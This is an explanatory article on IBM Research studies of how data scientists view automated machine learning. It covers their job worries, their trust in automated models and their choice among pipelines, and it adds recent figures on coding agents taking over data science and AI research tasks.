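# What data scientists think of automated machine learning: the IBM studies by Michael Muller, Dakuo Wang and colleagues

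## Automated machine learning and the IBM research group

Automated machine learning, or AutoML, is software that builds machine-learning models. A user supplies a table of data and names the column to predict. The software prepares the data, tries many kinds of model and returns the ones that predict best. Wang, Weisz and colleagues noted in *Human-AI Collaboration in Data Science* (2019) that Google, the start-ups H2O and DataRobot and several open-source projects all offered some version of AutoML. It appealed to organisations partly because they could not hire enough data scientists, who do this work by hand.

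Between 2019 and 2021 a group at IBM Research that included Dakuo Wang, Justin Weisz and Michael Muller studied how those people saw the software. IBM had a commercial interest in the answer, since it sells an AutoML product of its own, IBM AutoAI, which first appeared as part of its Watson Studio platform. (Wang and Weisz's paper uses "AutoAI" for the whole technology. Here "AutoML" means the technology and "IBM AutoAI" the product.)

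### What the software takes over

Suppose a phone company wants to predict which customers will cancel their contracts next month. It has a table with one row per past customer and columns for the date of joining, the monthly bill, the region, the number of calls to the support line and, last, whether the customer cancelled. This invented example follows the usual steps of a machine learning project.

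A data scientist starts by cleaning the data. Some rows have no bill and one region is spelled two ways, so she decides how to fill the gaps and merges the spellings. In *How do Data Science Workers Collaborate*, Zhang, Muller and Wang (2020) cite earlier estimates that preparing data takes 80% of the time in a project. She then does feature engineering, turning raw columns into new ones that help a model predict. For example, ten support calls from someone who joined in March are a worse sign than ten calls spread over a decade, so she might divide the number of calls by the months of membership.

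Then she picks an algorithm. Logistic regression multiplies each column by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees. Each algorithm has settings, or hyperparameters, such as the number of trees, that someone has to choose before training starts. Finally, she tests her models on rows she kept out of the training, because a model can do well on familiar rows by memorising them.

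A pipeline is the whole sequence of steps from raw data to working model, and AutoML builds and compares pipelines without a person at each step. Researchers first automated the steps separately. Deep Feature Synthesis and One Button Machine, for instance, generate features from linked database tables, while Auto-WEKA, Auto-sklearn and TPOT choose the algorithm, tune its settings and can combine several models into one. Commercial products then combined these steps, though unevenly. In *How Much Automation Does a Data Scientist Want*, Wang, Liao and colleagues (2021) divided a project into ten stages, from working out what the client needs to making decisions with the finished model. They observed that existing systems concentrated on model building and offered little help with preparing data or monitoring a model once it was in use.

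Say the phone company runs its table through such a system and gets three candidates back. The system shows them on a leaderboard, a ranked list of pipelines:

| Rank | Pipeline | Pairs in the right order | ROC AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | C: fill gaps, add "support calls per month", random forest with 200 trees | 17 of 20 | 0.85 |
| 2 | B: fill gaps, original columns, random forest with 100 trees | 16 of 20 | 0.80 |
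| 3 | A: fill gaps, original columns, logistic regression | 14 of 20 | 0.70 |

ROC AUC scores yes/no predictions by the chance that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one. The company held back nine customers for testing, of whom four had cancelled and five had stayed, which makes twenty pairs of one canceller and one stayer. Each model gives every customer a probability of cancelling. Pipeline C gave the canceller the higher probability in 17 of the 20 pairs, so it scored 0.85. A tie counts as half a pair. Guessing would score about 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1. A real test would use hundreds or thousands of rows, because with only nine, the difference between B and C is a single pair.

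The demo that the IBM researchers showed their interviewees in 2019 looked much like this. It had a panel tracking the progress of the job, which could take minutes or days, a diagram of the pipelines, and a leaderboard sorted by the score the user picked. *AutoAIViz* (Weidele, Weisz and colleagues, 2020) tested a leaderboard with extra columns for prediction time and "group disparity", a measure of bias between groups of people, but the pipeline with the highest ROC AUC was still on top.

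### The search and its blind spots

The search fits in one line:

(p̂, λ̂) = arg max S( M(p, λ, T), H )

Here p is a pipeline design (the cleaning, the features and the algorithm), λ is its settings, T is the training rows and M(p, λ, T) is the trained model. H is the held-out rows and S is the score. "Arg max" means the combination of p and λ that gives the highest score, which in the example is pipeline C.

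There are too many possible pipelines to try them all. Three ways to fill in missing values, ten sets of features, five algorithms and a hundred settings for each algorithm already make 15,000 models to train. To avoid training every one, Auto-WEKA and Auto-sklearn treat the choice of algorithm as another setting. They train a few pipelines, use the results to estimate how the score depends on the settings, train the next pipeline with settings that look promising, and repeat. Auto-sklearn can also start from settings that worked on earlier datasets. TPOT instead uses genetic programming, which alters and recombines pipelines over many rounds and keeps the better ones.

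When a search picks the best of several thousand scores on the same held-out rows, some of the top score's lead will be luck, so a careful team keeps another batch of rows for a final check. More computing and better statistics can deal with that sort of problem, but not with a mistake in the question, the data or the score, because the search takes all three as fixed.

The phone company presumably wants to offer discounts to customers who might cancel, so it needs to know which customers a discount would keep. These are not necessarily the customers most likely to cancel, some of whom are moving abroad. All three pipelines, including C, which performs best, predict only who will cancel.

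A flaw in the data can move a pipeline up the leaderboard. For example, a customer table might have a column called "final bill issued", which clerks fill in only after a customer has left. Any pipeline that uses this column to predict who will leave will score close to 1 and rank near the top, but it will be useless next month, when the column is empty for every current customer. Testing on held-out rows doesn't catch the error, since those rows come from the same table and have the same flaw.

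ROC AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. If every probability from pipeline C were halved, its score would stay at 0.85, but the company would expect half as many cancellations. ROC AUC also counts every pair equally, even if one of the cancellers is a business account worth a hundred of the others.

Wang and colleagues quote a version of this worry from Gil and colleagues' guidelines for AutoML systems, which warn that without knowledge of the subject, a model may do well on the search criteria and still contradict what people know about the data and its context. The research question can also change during a project. Mao and colleagues, a team that included Wang and Muller, interviewed biomedical scientists and the data scientists who worked with them. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, the biomedical scientists kept revising their research question as results came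 in, since finding the right question was much of the point. The data scientists had worked hard to optimise a model for the old question and felt that their partners were wasting their time. A faster search would have reduced the work lost with each discarded model, but the two groups would still have had to work out which question to ask.

### Muller's route to the subject

Muller worked for decades on how people take part in the design of technology before he turned to AutoML. He earned a PhD in cognitive psychology from Rutgers University in 1983 and worked from 1984 to 1991 at Bellcore, the research company of the American regional telephone companies. He developed PICTIVE there around 1990. PICTIVE is a method of participatory design, in which the users of a system are partners in designing it.

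In a PICTIVE session, users, developers, marketers and others with a stake in a product mock up its screens together with coloured paper, sticky notes, markers and scissors, while a video camera records them. Muller, Smith and colleagues (1992) explain in *Designing a Groupware Implementation of a Manual Participatory Design Process* that the materials are simple because prototyping software puts users at a disadvantage to professional programmers, whereas nearly everyone is about equally good with paper and scissors. The paper also describes their attempt to build a computer version for people in different places. They were uneasy about this and asked, "Will our technological improvements impair the social process that we want to support?"

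Like PICTIVE, the AutoML studies focus on the people who have to use a system, but they are not participatory design in the same sense. The researchers interviewed, surveyed and tested data scientists but did not design the product with them.

After Bellcore, Muller worked at the telephone company U S WEST and briefly at Microsoft, then at IBM Research from 1999 to 2025. He is now an independent researcher in human-centered AI, according to his website.

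### Five ways of intervening in data

The paper that best explains his interest in automation is mainly about how data science professionals handle their data. *How Data Science Workers Work with Data* (Muller, Lange and colleagues, 2019), presented at CHI, the leading conference on human-computer interaction, draws on interviews with 21 of these professionals. It challenges a common picture of data science, in which the data are unambiguous and the analysis moves through regular steps. The researchers preferred the term "data science worker", which covers managers and domain experts (people who know the field that the data describe) as well as data scientists.

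From the interviews they drew five approaches to data and placed them along a scale of human intervention. The phone company's table can illustrate each one:

- Discovery, or data "as given": an analyst finds the billing records and uses them as they are.
- Capture: someone decides what to record in the first place, say calls to the support line but not complaints on social media.
- Curation: the analyst drops test accounts, merges duplicate customers and settles which rows are fit to use.
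- Design: she shapes the data for the purpose, as when she divides support calls by months of membership.
- Creation: the company needs a column that doesn't exist yet, such as the reason each customer left, and asks staff to read old call notes and fill it in.

The study's 21 interviews can establish that people do these things and how they describe them, but not how common each practice is. The finding that matters for AutoML, that the workers had developed an intuitive sense of their data and actively shaped that data, doesn't depend on those frequencies. *Trust in AutoML*, a later paper from the group (Drozdal, Dass and colleagues, 2020), summarises the argument that data scientists are involved in making the data much as artists are involved with their material, which makes the work more like craft than engineering.

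The five interventions show that people make judgments about the data before the search in the formula starts. The search treats T and H as given, but somebody has already captured, curated and perhaps created what is in them. Even when an AutoML system fills gaps in the data automatically, the method it uses involves a judgment. If an empty cell under "support calls" means that the customer never called, filling it with the average is wrong, and only someone who knows how the company keeps its records can tell whether it does.

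For some interventions, one could fairly argue for a fixed rule over people's intuitions about data, which are often bad, because a rule is at least consistent and open to inspection. The software can test whether "support calls per month" is a useful column, for example, by trying it and looking at the score. The argument doesn't work for defining the column to be predicted, because changing the definition changes what a correct prediction is. If a company starts counting customers who move to a much cheaper plan as having cancelled, the scores before and after measure different things, so comparing them can't show which definition was better.

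Muller kept working on this part of the problem. *Configurations of Data Science Teams*, an account on his website of his research on data work, describes a 2021 study of how teams label data with the "ground truth" that a model learns to predict. Some teams fixed their labels in advance and some planned for revisions. Others had to improvise, and clients sometimes imposed new requirements after a full set of labels was finished. In a 2022 paper, he and Angelika Strohmayer described data work as a "forgettance stack", in which each step may add assumptions to the data and the next step tends to make people forget them. A score of 0.85 at the end of such a stack looks like a plain fact about the customers, but it also depends on everything people decided at each step.

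### Who wrote which study

Five later papers from the group are about data science teams or AutoML. They cover how data scientists expected AutoML to affect their jobs, what makes them trust it, and how much of their work they want it to take over. They also include a survey of how teams collaborate.

| Year | Authors | Method | Sample | Muller's place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | Wang and colleagues | Semi-structured interviews, with a demo | 20 IBM data scientists | Third of nine |
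| 2020 | Zhang and colleagues | Online survey, January to April 2019 | 183 IBM employees | Second of three, equal contribution with Zhang |
| 2020 | Drozdal and colleagues | Think-aloud pilot, then an experiment and a card-sorting task | 4 students, then 20 students | Seventh of nine |
| 2020 | Weidele and colleagues | Usability study of a visualisation | 10 professional data scientists | Fourth of seven |
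| 2021 | Wang and colleagues | Online survey, May 2020 | 217 qualified respondents | Seventh of eight |

Muller and Dakuo Wang are the only people named on all five papers and on the 2019 CHI paper. Muller was the first of eight authors on the CHI paper but third on the interview study, the best known of the group's papers on AutoML, so it is a mistake to cite that study's findings as his alone. Wang and Weisz contributed equally to it and did the coding, reading roughly 400 pages of transcripts and sorting what the data scientists had said into themes. The group also worked with researchers outside IBM. Zhang was at the University of Washington and MIT, and the first four names on the trust experiments paper were from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State.

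## Whether automation would replace data scientists

In 2019 Wang and colleagues interviewed 20 data scientists at IBM about their work and how AutoML might affect it. They recruited them through snowball sampling, starting with colleagues they knew and building up the sample from there. All 20 had "data scientist" in their job title and were working on a project. Eleven were women, three were managers or directors, and 11 worked in healthcare, often with patient records.

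Each interview lasted 35 to 60 minutes. The researchers asked about the person's projects and team, then about any experience with AutoML, and then showed everyone the demo with the leaderboard. Eleven of the 20 had heard of AutoML before, but only five had tried it, so most of the answers were predictions by people who had just seen a demo. Some later papers from the group wrongly describe the sample as 30 people with no experience of AutoML.

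### Time saved and skill lost

The 20 informants (I1 to I20) mostly liked the prospect of saving time. About a quarter were consultants who typically had six or 12 weeks to show a client what data science could do, so a quick first model would help them. I11, a consultant, valued AutoML for providing a baseline score to improve on. I15, a manager, hoped for "just good enough" models so that the business could use more of them.

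The data scientists worried mostly about skill. I20 feared that people who had never learned the mathematics would apply automated models lazily. I12 pictured a business analyst who knows little about machine learning, gets a model out of the tool and stops there. I13 thought experts would lose something too, because data scientists learn a lot about the data while building a model by hand.

Some informants doubted the value of a higher score. I7 pointed out that data scientists may be more interested in knowing which factors are associated with an outcome, and why, than in predicting it. I9 built models for hospitals, which preferred a model from the published literature even when a new one performed better.

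One interviewee, I11, had tried an AutoML tool on a problem his team had already solved. He gave it barely cleaned data, and it beat the team's model. The team then rebuilt its model along the lines the tool recommended, but I11 stopped using the tool. In the interview, he wondered whether this was because it felt like cheating or because he sensed that each use brought him closer to losing his job.

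I14 had the opposite experience. She uploaded data to an early prototype, got an uninformative error message and couldn't continue, yet she still liked the idea of automation. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but they are a reason not to assume that data scientists will adopt whatever performs well.

### Scatter and gather

The informants described a way of working together that the researchers called "scatter-gather". A team meets to discuss the goals and the data. Its members then analyse the data separately, meet again to compare what they have learned, and repeat the cycle until the project ends. In I3's team, each person tried a different kind of model, while I5's team divided the work by component. The teams consulted domain experts at the meetings. I18 said that the team and the client might work out a method together, but that "coding in and of itself isn't really collaborative".

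The AutoML systems of the time suited the scatter phase, in which one person cleans data and builds models alone. Wang and colleagues thought the software could also help in the meetings, by tracking what each member had tried, suggesting an analysis that nobody had run, or requesting a domain expert when it needed the data explained.

A survey of 183 IBM employees from the same year supports part of this picture. Zhang and colleagues recruited them through the company's data science channels on Slack, a workplace chat service. During feature engineering, respondents rarely used meetings or calls and used chat and email relatively little, as one would expect in a scatter phase. But they did share code. The researchers sorted the 76 respondents who had named their tools into three groups, and between 68% and 85% of each group expected others to reuse their code. In the group that relied on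 GitHub and Slack, everyone read and reused other people's code.

Survey respondents also described a larger role for domain experts than the interviewees did, reporting them as active at every stage of a project, including the technical ones. This may be because Wang and colleagues interviewed only data scientists, while Zhang and colleagues also surveyed managers and domain experts. The difference matters for jobs because a domain expert who already takes part in feature engineering is closer to doing the analysis alone than one who only attends meetings.

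### Collaborator, teacher or data scientist

Wang and colleagues identified three possible roles for AutoML from the interviews. One was as a collaborator that would do the tedious parts and leave people to adjust the result. Interviewee I12 thought it would help most with preparing data, while I20 wanted to see which types of model did well and have the team work on those.

In a teaching role, AutoML would show users how it built a model. I20 wanted to keep the generated code as an example for the next regression problem, and I13 wanted the software to cite a research paper for its choices. The researchers hoped that explanations would also make AutoML safer for novices. Explanations would help novices who read them, but probably not the analyst I12 had in mind, who takes the first result as final.

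The third role for automation was to replace data scientists altogether. I15, a manager, asked who would want to keep paying data scientists $200,000 a year to repeat the same steps. I15 expected companies to need fewer data scientists, who would do "higher value work" in a central team while "citizen data analysts" in the business units did the rest.

### The argument from domain knowledge

Most informants nevertheless expected to keep their jobs. Their reasoning, put together from several interviews, runs like this:

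1. A useful model depends on knowledge of the field that the data describe.
2. AutoML cannot infer that knowledge from the data.
3. Getting the knowledge from domain experts and putting it into the system is the data scientist's work.
4. So data scientists' jobs will change, but they will remain.

I12 gave the example of insurance claims data, which have no entry for an emergency-room visit, only procedure and billing codes. A single visit can produce a set of these codes. A domain expert has to explain which codes make up a visit, and I12 then has to write a lot of database code to find them.

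Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will return to the emergency room within a month. Someone must first define what counts as a visit, because the data has no column for the outcome yet. If the definition leaves out the code for patients who arrive by ambulance, every pipeline on the leaderboard will learn to predict the wrong thing, and the scores won't reveal the mistake.

The premise that models need domain knowledge holds up well, even in I11's story. His tool won without any real cleaning of the data, but his team had already solved the problem it was given, so somebody had already chosen the question and assembled the data.

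The claim that AutoML could not infer such knowledge was also fair in 2019, because the software had access to little more than the table. Language models can now supply some of it because they learn from public text, which includes guides to medical billing codes. They can draft a definition of an emergency-room visit and write the query that finds one. But they can't learn from public text that a particular hospital bills its overnight observation ward under emergency codes. A system with access to the hospital's documents could look that up if someone had written it down, but often nobody has. Zhang and colleagues found little use of documents during feature engineering, and in their three groups only 40% to 64% kept a data dictionary, which explains what each column means.

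The third step, which assigns this work to data scientists, is the weakest. I7 asked whether a separate data scientist would be needed if a domain expert could do data science alone. The expert who explains the billing codes already knows what a visit is, and may need I12 mainly to write the query.

People without technical jobs have since started doing this kind of work. OpenAI's *how agents are transforming work* reports that the company's non-technical staff regularly use Codex, its coding agent, to transform data and do structured analysis. An agent is a program built on a language model that carries out a task over many steps. The number of non-developers at OpenAI who use Codex has grown twelvefold since August 2025.

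*Augmenting Human Intelligence* (2023), an IBM position statement on AI and work, later called the effect that I7 had in mind "shift-right intelligence-augmentation". In this effect, AI help for one worker makes a neighbouring worker's tasks obsolete. A tool that augments the doctor may thus replace the data scientist, so a promise to augment people is hard to assess without knowing which people it covers.

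I7 also saw the difficulty with this, asking how someone who had never coded or built a model could understand the results. *Large Language Models in the Data Science Lifecycle* (2025), a research review, likewise concludes that language models make analysis accessible to non-experts but have problems that must be solved before organisations can rely on them for critical work. Data scientists might then spend more time checking other people's analyses.

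Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not determine how many jobs will remain. I14 was not worried, because people would still have to understand the problem and decide on a solution. I15 in effect agreed that people would still have to do this, but expected fewer data scientists. If modelling becomes cheaper, a company can cut staff or build more models, and I15 had mentioned both possibilities.

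### IBM employees interviewing IBM employees

Employees who know their employer's view may repeat it when a colleague interviews them, and all 20 informants worked for IBM, as did eight of the study's nine authors. IBM also had an AutoML product to sell. The company's stated position is that AI should augment human intelligence, not replace it. The document that sets this out dates from 2023, four years after the interviews, and Muller and Werner Geyer, another author of the study, contributed to it. But the idea is an old one at IBM, and the document quotes Thomas Watson Jr., the company's second president, who wanted its machines to be only tools that extend what their users can do.

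The informants don't seem to have held back much, though. I1 said of AutoML, "I hate it, but it is the future." I11 admitted to fearing for his job, and I15 talked openly about needing fewer people. The objection applies more strongly to the researchers' recommendation that designers aim to augment data scientists rather than automate them, which matches company policy. They based it partly on the informants' confidence that AutoML would work as a collaborator. That confidence is good evidence of how data scientists felt, but poor evidence of what the software would be able to do or what employers would use it for.

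Interviewing people at other companies would not have removed every bias, because data scientists anywhere have a reason to believe that their work is safe. According to IBM, a later study led by Wang found that people in each data science role thought their own activities were too complex to automate, but tended to think that other people's could be automated more easily.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people at one company may not represent the profession. Almost all their informants worked in teams of two or three data scientists, so larger teams that share code may not follow the scatter-gather pattern. Three-quarters of the informants had never used AutoML and could only predict how it would affect them. The researchers did not interview the executives, project managers or clients of data science teams, and they left open whether executives would cut those teams. This is a serious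 gap in a study of job security, because data scientists don't make that decision.

### Whether agents now do the investigative part

I20 was not worried about AutoML either, but thought the job would disappear if software took over the "investigative part", meaning "figuring out what even needs to go into" the AutoML tool. This covers both finding the right data and getting them into shape, as I12 did with the billing codes, and deciding which question to ask.

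*LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (Rahman and Bhuiyan, 2025) compared 45 data science agents across six stages of a project. Most concentrated on exploring data, drawing charts and building models, and neglected understanding what the business needs. A system's design is only a rough guide to what it can do, but performance tests were also limited. *Measuring Data Science Automation* (2025) found that most tests examined either assistants that follow a person's instructions or agents that work entirely alone. Few examined people and software sharing a task, the arrangement the IBM informants had expected.

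The best figures since then come from AI companies, whose researchers train models and analyse experiments much as data scientists do. OpenAI reported on its own staff in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the company estimated that its agents completed 23% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human help in March, and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents did far better at watching training runs for problems (79%) than at writing the code that runs finished models for users (25%). OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they handed over, so better agents may not account for the whole rise.

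In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report from the independent evaluator METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also concluded that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. However, OpenAI's figures cover tasks that someone had already defined.

People still made most of those decisions at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report from September, staff set the research priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that agents produced, though that share is a weak measure, since a decision to drop a project can take one sentence. The report also found that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

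By November the division of labour was less clear. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), from The Rundown AI, describes interviews in which OpenAI researchers still criticised the agents' judgment. For GPT-6 Astra, they credited people with the ideas they discussed, but they said Codex had helped generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their edge in ideas would last. At Anthropic, Claude led 26% of AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means doing most of a task under human supervision, from a broad prompt that leaves more of the investigation to the agent than a precise one would. Anthropic based the figure partly on Claude's own ratings.

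Academic scientists divide work with AI in a similar way. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists often asked the AI to suggest a direction to investigate, but they usually brought their own specific research questions and asked it to refine or evaluate them.

So I20's condition is partly met. Agents can now do much of the data preparation for a model and also propose questions, but people still mostly choose among those questions. Data scientists in ordinary companies may have somewhat longer than AI researchers before automation could replace them, because so much of what they need to know is in the heads of colleagues and clients.

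It is harder to say how many data scientists a company will need, because a success rate on tasks does not translate directly into a number of jobs. OpenAI came closest to asking this when it surveyed 101 people about a hypothetical trade. The median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. That fits I15's prediction of smaller teams, but a choice about three months doesn't show whether a team that small could manage for years.

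## What makes data scientists trust an automated model

In a data science team of any size, somebody has to decide whether to use the models that the software builds. The IBM studies treat this as a matter of trust, a word that covers four different things. A data scientist at the phone company might trust the AutoML tool, meaning that she expects it to do its job well. She might trust pipeline C in particular. She might be willing to deploy pipeline C, which means letting it decide who gets a discount. Finally, whether pipeline C deserves her trust depends on how well it does with next month's customers.

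If pipeline C relies on the "final bill issued" column, a data scientist may mistakenly trust and deploy it. One participant in a study by Drozdal and colleagues would have kept trusting an AutoML tool even after it produced a model too inaccurate to deploy. That is reasonable, since a good tool can produce a bad model from bad data. Questionnaires can record how people feel about a tool or a model and whether they say they would deploy it, but only testing the model can show whether they are right.

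### What the interviewees asked for

In interviews in 2019, Wang and colleagues asked the 20 IBM data scientists what would make them trust AutoML. I1 said that people don't want a black box, a model whose workings they can't inspect. I4 wanted an automatic pipeline that also showed how the tool had built the model and which parameters it had used. I10 cared about accurate results. I5 would trust a tested product and didn't want to see its code, because he could write it himself.

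I7 wanted to work with the data first and to get an explanation of why the software had cleaned it in a certain way. I7 would not trust a tool that simply took a table and returned a model. I7 wanted more than I10 did, and this approach would catch more problems. A high score can come from a leaked column, like the phone company's final bills, and someone who has gone through the table is more likely to notice that than someone who looks only at the score.

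Data scientists also have to persuade other people to trust a model. I12 had met vice presidents at other companies who didn't trust machine learning at all. I13 won over such audiences with stories about single customers, such as a 25-year-old who runs in the same park every month, hasn't missed a run in five years and therefore buys more shoes. After hearing this, people said they trusted the model. A story like this can explain one prediction, but it doesn't show how often the model is wrong, because even a poor model gets some customers right and the presenter picks which ones to talk about.

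### More trust in the same four models

Drozdal and colleagues, including Muller, tested whether showing people more information about an automated model would raise their trust in it. They started with a pilot in which four graduate students tried AutoML products from Google, Microsoft, IBM and H2O for half an hour each. Every student preferred a different product, and none understood what the products were doing. One said, "I have no idea what was done to the data."

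For the main experiment, the researchers ran IBM AutoAI on a census dataset to decide loan applications, and it produced four pipelines. They put screenshots of the run into packets, with IBM's name removed. Twenty students with some experience of machine learning each reviewed two packets in random order. The basic packet contained what the product normally displayed, including the data table, a diagram of how it created the pipelines, and their scores. The fuller packet added one view. For ten students, this was charts showing how the values in each column were distributed, with written explanations to stand in for a domain expert. For the other ten, it was a diagram of how the tool had engineered new features.

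The students rated their trust in the tool through four statements, such as "I can depend on the tool." Average trust was 3.2 out of 5 with the basic packet and 4.1 with the fuller one, while understanding rose from 3.6 to 4.0. Their answers about deployment changed more sharply: 17 of the 20 (85%) would not have deployed any of the models with the basic packet, but 16 (80%) would have deployed one with the fuller packet. Those 16 included seven of the ten who saw the data charts and nine of the ten who saw the diagram, a difference too small to mean much in groups of that size.

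Both packets, however, described the same run, with the same four models and the same kinds of scores. So at least 13 students must have rejected all four models in one packet and accepted one of them in the other.

This isn't necessarily irrational, since someone who looks at the distributions and finds nothing odd has some reason to trust the models. The experiment shows that the extra views increased trust, but the researchers did not vary the quality of the models, so they could not check whether the views helped anyone tell a good model from a bad one. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, describes *appropriate* reliance as accepting correct output and overriding incorrect output case by case. Researchers could test for this by adding a fifth pipeline with a leaked column. A good display should then make people more willing to deploy the sound pipelines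 and less willing to deploy the leaky one.

The same students also sorted 27 cards, each naming a piece of information, by how important it was for trust:

| Average rank | Information on the card |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Evaluation metrics |
| 2 | Charts of model performance |
| 3 | How the tool prepared the raw data |
| 4 | The meaning of each column |
| 5 | The distribution of each column |
| 24 | How the data was split for training and testing |
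| 25 | How the tool engineered features |
| 26 | The model's hyperparameters |
| 27 | How the tool tuned the hyperparameters |

The students understandably ranked scores first, but they ranked the split between training and test rows near the bottom, even though a faulty split makes scores unreliable. The low rank for feature engineering is also odd, since nine of the ten students who had seen a diagram of it were ready to deploy a model. The information people say they need to trust a model may not be the information that persuades them.

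Individual students' views also differed widely from the averages. Six said that information about the raw data mattered most to them, while two did not want to see it. Two others said that hyperparameters would matter more in research than in approving loans. Because the participants were students who reviewed screenshots for about an hour, the ranking shows at most what people want when they first see a tool, not what would keep a professional's trust over months of use.

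### Choosing among 24 pipelines

Weidele and colleagues, again including Muller, showed ten professional data scientists AutoAIViz, which draws all the pipelines from a search in one chart. The chart has a vertical axis for each property of a pipeline, such as its algorithm, prediction time and ROC AUC. Each pipeline is a coloured line that runs from left to right and crosses each axis at the pipeline's value for that property. Clicking on a step, such as the algorithm, opens further axes for that step's settings. A leaderboard sits below the chart.

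The data scientists spent 10 to 15 minutes using the chart and the leaderboard to answer 17 questions. Their average rating of their own understanding rose from 2.4 to 3.6 out of 5. Trust rose from 2.7 to 3.3, but with only ten people this increase was not statistically significant. The researchers thought a larger sample might have made it significant. They had no comparison group, so some of either increase could have come from spending time with any AutoML display.

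Most of the questions asked for facts, such as how many pipelines the search had produced. Correct answers to those show that people could read the display, not that they could judge a model. One question came closer to judgment, asking each person to pick the best of the 24 pipelines in their own opinion:

- Four people chose the pipeline at the top of the leaderboard, which had the highest ROC AUC.
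- Five chose a slightly less accurate pipeline that had about half the group disparity and made predictions twice as fast.
- One chose a pipeline with no group disparity at all and an ROC AUC of 0.500.

A model that gives every applicant the same probability scores 0.5, the level of guessing, because every pair is a tie. It has no disparity between groups because it treats everyone alike, but it is useless for deciding between applicants.

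The researchers accepted all ten answers because they had asked for an opinion. That seems right for the first nine people. Whether a small loss of accuracy is worth a large cut in disparity depends on what the model will be used for and whom its errors would hurt, so no score can determine it. The tenth choice seems hard to justify for any use.

Six people used only the leaderboard to make this decision, four used both the leaderboard and the new chart, and nobody relied on the chart alone. The chart may have helped people understand the search, but the leaderboard's columns for disparity and prediction time were enough to give someone a reason not to choose the top-scoring model.

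### Better scores, less confidence

Unlike these two studies, *AutoDS* (Wang, Andres and colleagues, 2021) had participants build a model themselves. Its five authors were all at IBM Research and did not include Muller. They recruited 30 professional data scientists from a multinational technology company and gave each one up to 30 minutes to build the best model they could for predicting heart disease. Half used AutoDS, a prototype AutoML system. The other half wrote Python in a notebook, a document that mixes code with text. The researchers had already loaded the data into the notebook and suggested five algorithms.

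| | AutoDS | Notebook |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who made an error in their submission | 0 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| Average ROC AUC of the final model | 0.919 | 0.899 (the 8 without errors) |
| Average confidence in the model, out of 5 | 2.4 | 3.3 |

The errors were basic. Some people tested their model on its training data, and others reported a different score from the one the instructions asked for. AutoDS users got eight pipelines in less than five minutes on average, whereas notebook users took 15 minutes to produce their first. Yet AutoDS users said they would be less confident in deploying their model than notebook users did.

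The researchers saw this as a problem for AutoML and called for better explanations of why a system makes its choices. But a score of 2.4 out of 5 seems about right for a medical model built in half an hour. The data covered only 303 patients, nobody had a doctor to consult, and one AutoDS user was unsure about the features that the tool had created.

The higher scores are also weak evidence that AutoDS users' models would do better on new patients. The difference of 0.02 was statistically significant across participants, so AutoDS users probably did submit better-scoring models on this dataset. But if a quarter of the 303 patients were held out for testing, an ROC AUC near 0.9 would have a standard error of roughly 0.04, twice the difference.

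The notebook users' confidence is harder to defend. They had the same patient data and the same half hour, and their average confidence of 3.3 includes the seven people who had made errors. People who write a model by hand should know what went into it, which is a fair reason to trust it more, but those seven evidently didn't. The researchers suggested that putting work into a model may make people more confident in it. If so, this bias affected the notebook users but not the AutoDS users.

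Something similar may have happened within the AutoDS group. Seven of its 15 members did not submit the pipeline with the highest score, some because they had already spent time inspecting and adjusting an earlier one. Seven people edited the code that AutoDS generated. Two of them improved the score, two submitted a slightly worse model and three abandoned their changes.

The AutoDS users' trust in AutoML in general rose from 2.7 to 3.5 during the session, and all 15 wanted to use such a tool in their daily work. A data scientist can value a tool that produces eight candidate models in five minutes without wanting to use any of them to diagnose patients.

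The study also reports that AutoDS users who spent longer on the leaderboard and inspected more pipelines ended up with higher-scoring models. This is weak evidence that careful checking helps, because the analysis used 11 factors to explain the scores of 15 people. With so few people per factor, such patterns can easily arise by chance.

### Checking an agent's analysis

An agent can return a finished analysis with code, charts and a written explanation. This gives users more to inspect than a leaderboard does, and often more than they read. In *MUSE*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) observed and interviewed seven data scientists who used AI coding tools. Three of them did not inspect every step and relied on the tool unless an output looked wrong. Someone who works this way will miss a wrong result that looks plausible, such as a score of 0.85 that depends on a leaked column.

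Chen and colleagues then built a system that turns an agent's log into summaries at five levels of detail and flags suspicious steps. In a test with 15 people, its users finished faster and were more confident in their results. As with Drozdal and colleagues' extra charts, the added confidence is an improvement only if the results are sound.

People's ratings of a tool are not always a good measure of how well it helps them. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared several aids for checking the answers of an AI tool that extracts data from texts. Explanations written by a language model let people check quickly, but also led them to trust the tool too much and miss more of its errors. If the experiment had measured only trust, the explanations would have looked like a success. Helpful designs can also get low ratings. Buçinca and colleagues found that designs that prompted people to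 think harder reduced over-reliance on AI, but people liked the most effective designs least.

That finding comes from the review of earlier work in *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues, 2026). The study's own participants were more demanding. The researchers watched ten scientists who study the arrangement of cells in tissue use Claude Science, an AI workbench from Anthropic, on their own data. All ten said that an explanation and the code would not be enough for them to trust a result they couldn't see. Asked about ten stages of their work, they rated inspection as essential in 75 of 100 answers. Four opened a separate image viewer to check the agent's work, much as I7 had wanted to work with the data directly.

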